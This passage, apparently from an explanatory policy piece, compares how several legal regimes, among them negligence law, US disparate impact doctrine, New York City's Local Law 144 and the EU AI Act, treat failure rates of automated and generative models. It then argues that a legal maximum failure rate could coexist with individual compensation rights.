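| Board's test for an anonymous model | A result: an "insignificant" chance of a leak | No figure |
| Georgia negligence law | A process: reasonable care | Any rate that reasonable care leaves |
| US disparate impact | A result, unless the employer can justify the disparity | No fixed limit; a selection ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign |
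| New York City's Local Law 144 | A process: an audit, publication and notice | Any rate, if the employer publishes the audit |
| EU AI Act | Mostly a process, plus "appropriate" accuracy | The level the provider declares |

None of these rules sets a maximum failure rate for a generative model. The AI Act comes closest, since it makes providers choose thresholds and publish a figure, but it lets them decide what that figure is. A rule that only requires a process can also achieve little if nobody enforces it. Mills reports that a state audit in December 2025 found New York City's enforcement of its law ineffective, although the city has since begun to issue fines.

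A law can set a maximum failure rate for the systems companies may use and still let each person harmed claim compensation. Aviation already works this way, since an airline owes compensation to its passengers after a crash even if the aircraft met the regulators' limit. Lawmakers have an understandable reason to avoid setting such a limit, because a law that tolerated unfair results for one applicant in 1,000 would seem to make the discrimination against that applicant lawful, but the applicant would keep the right to compensation.
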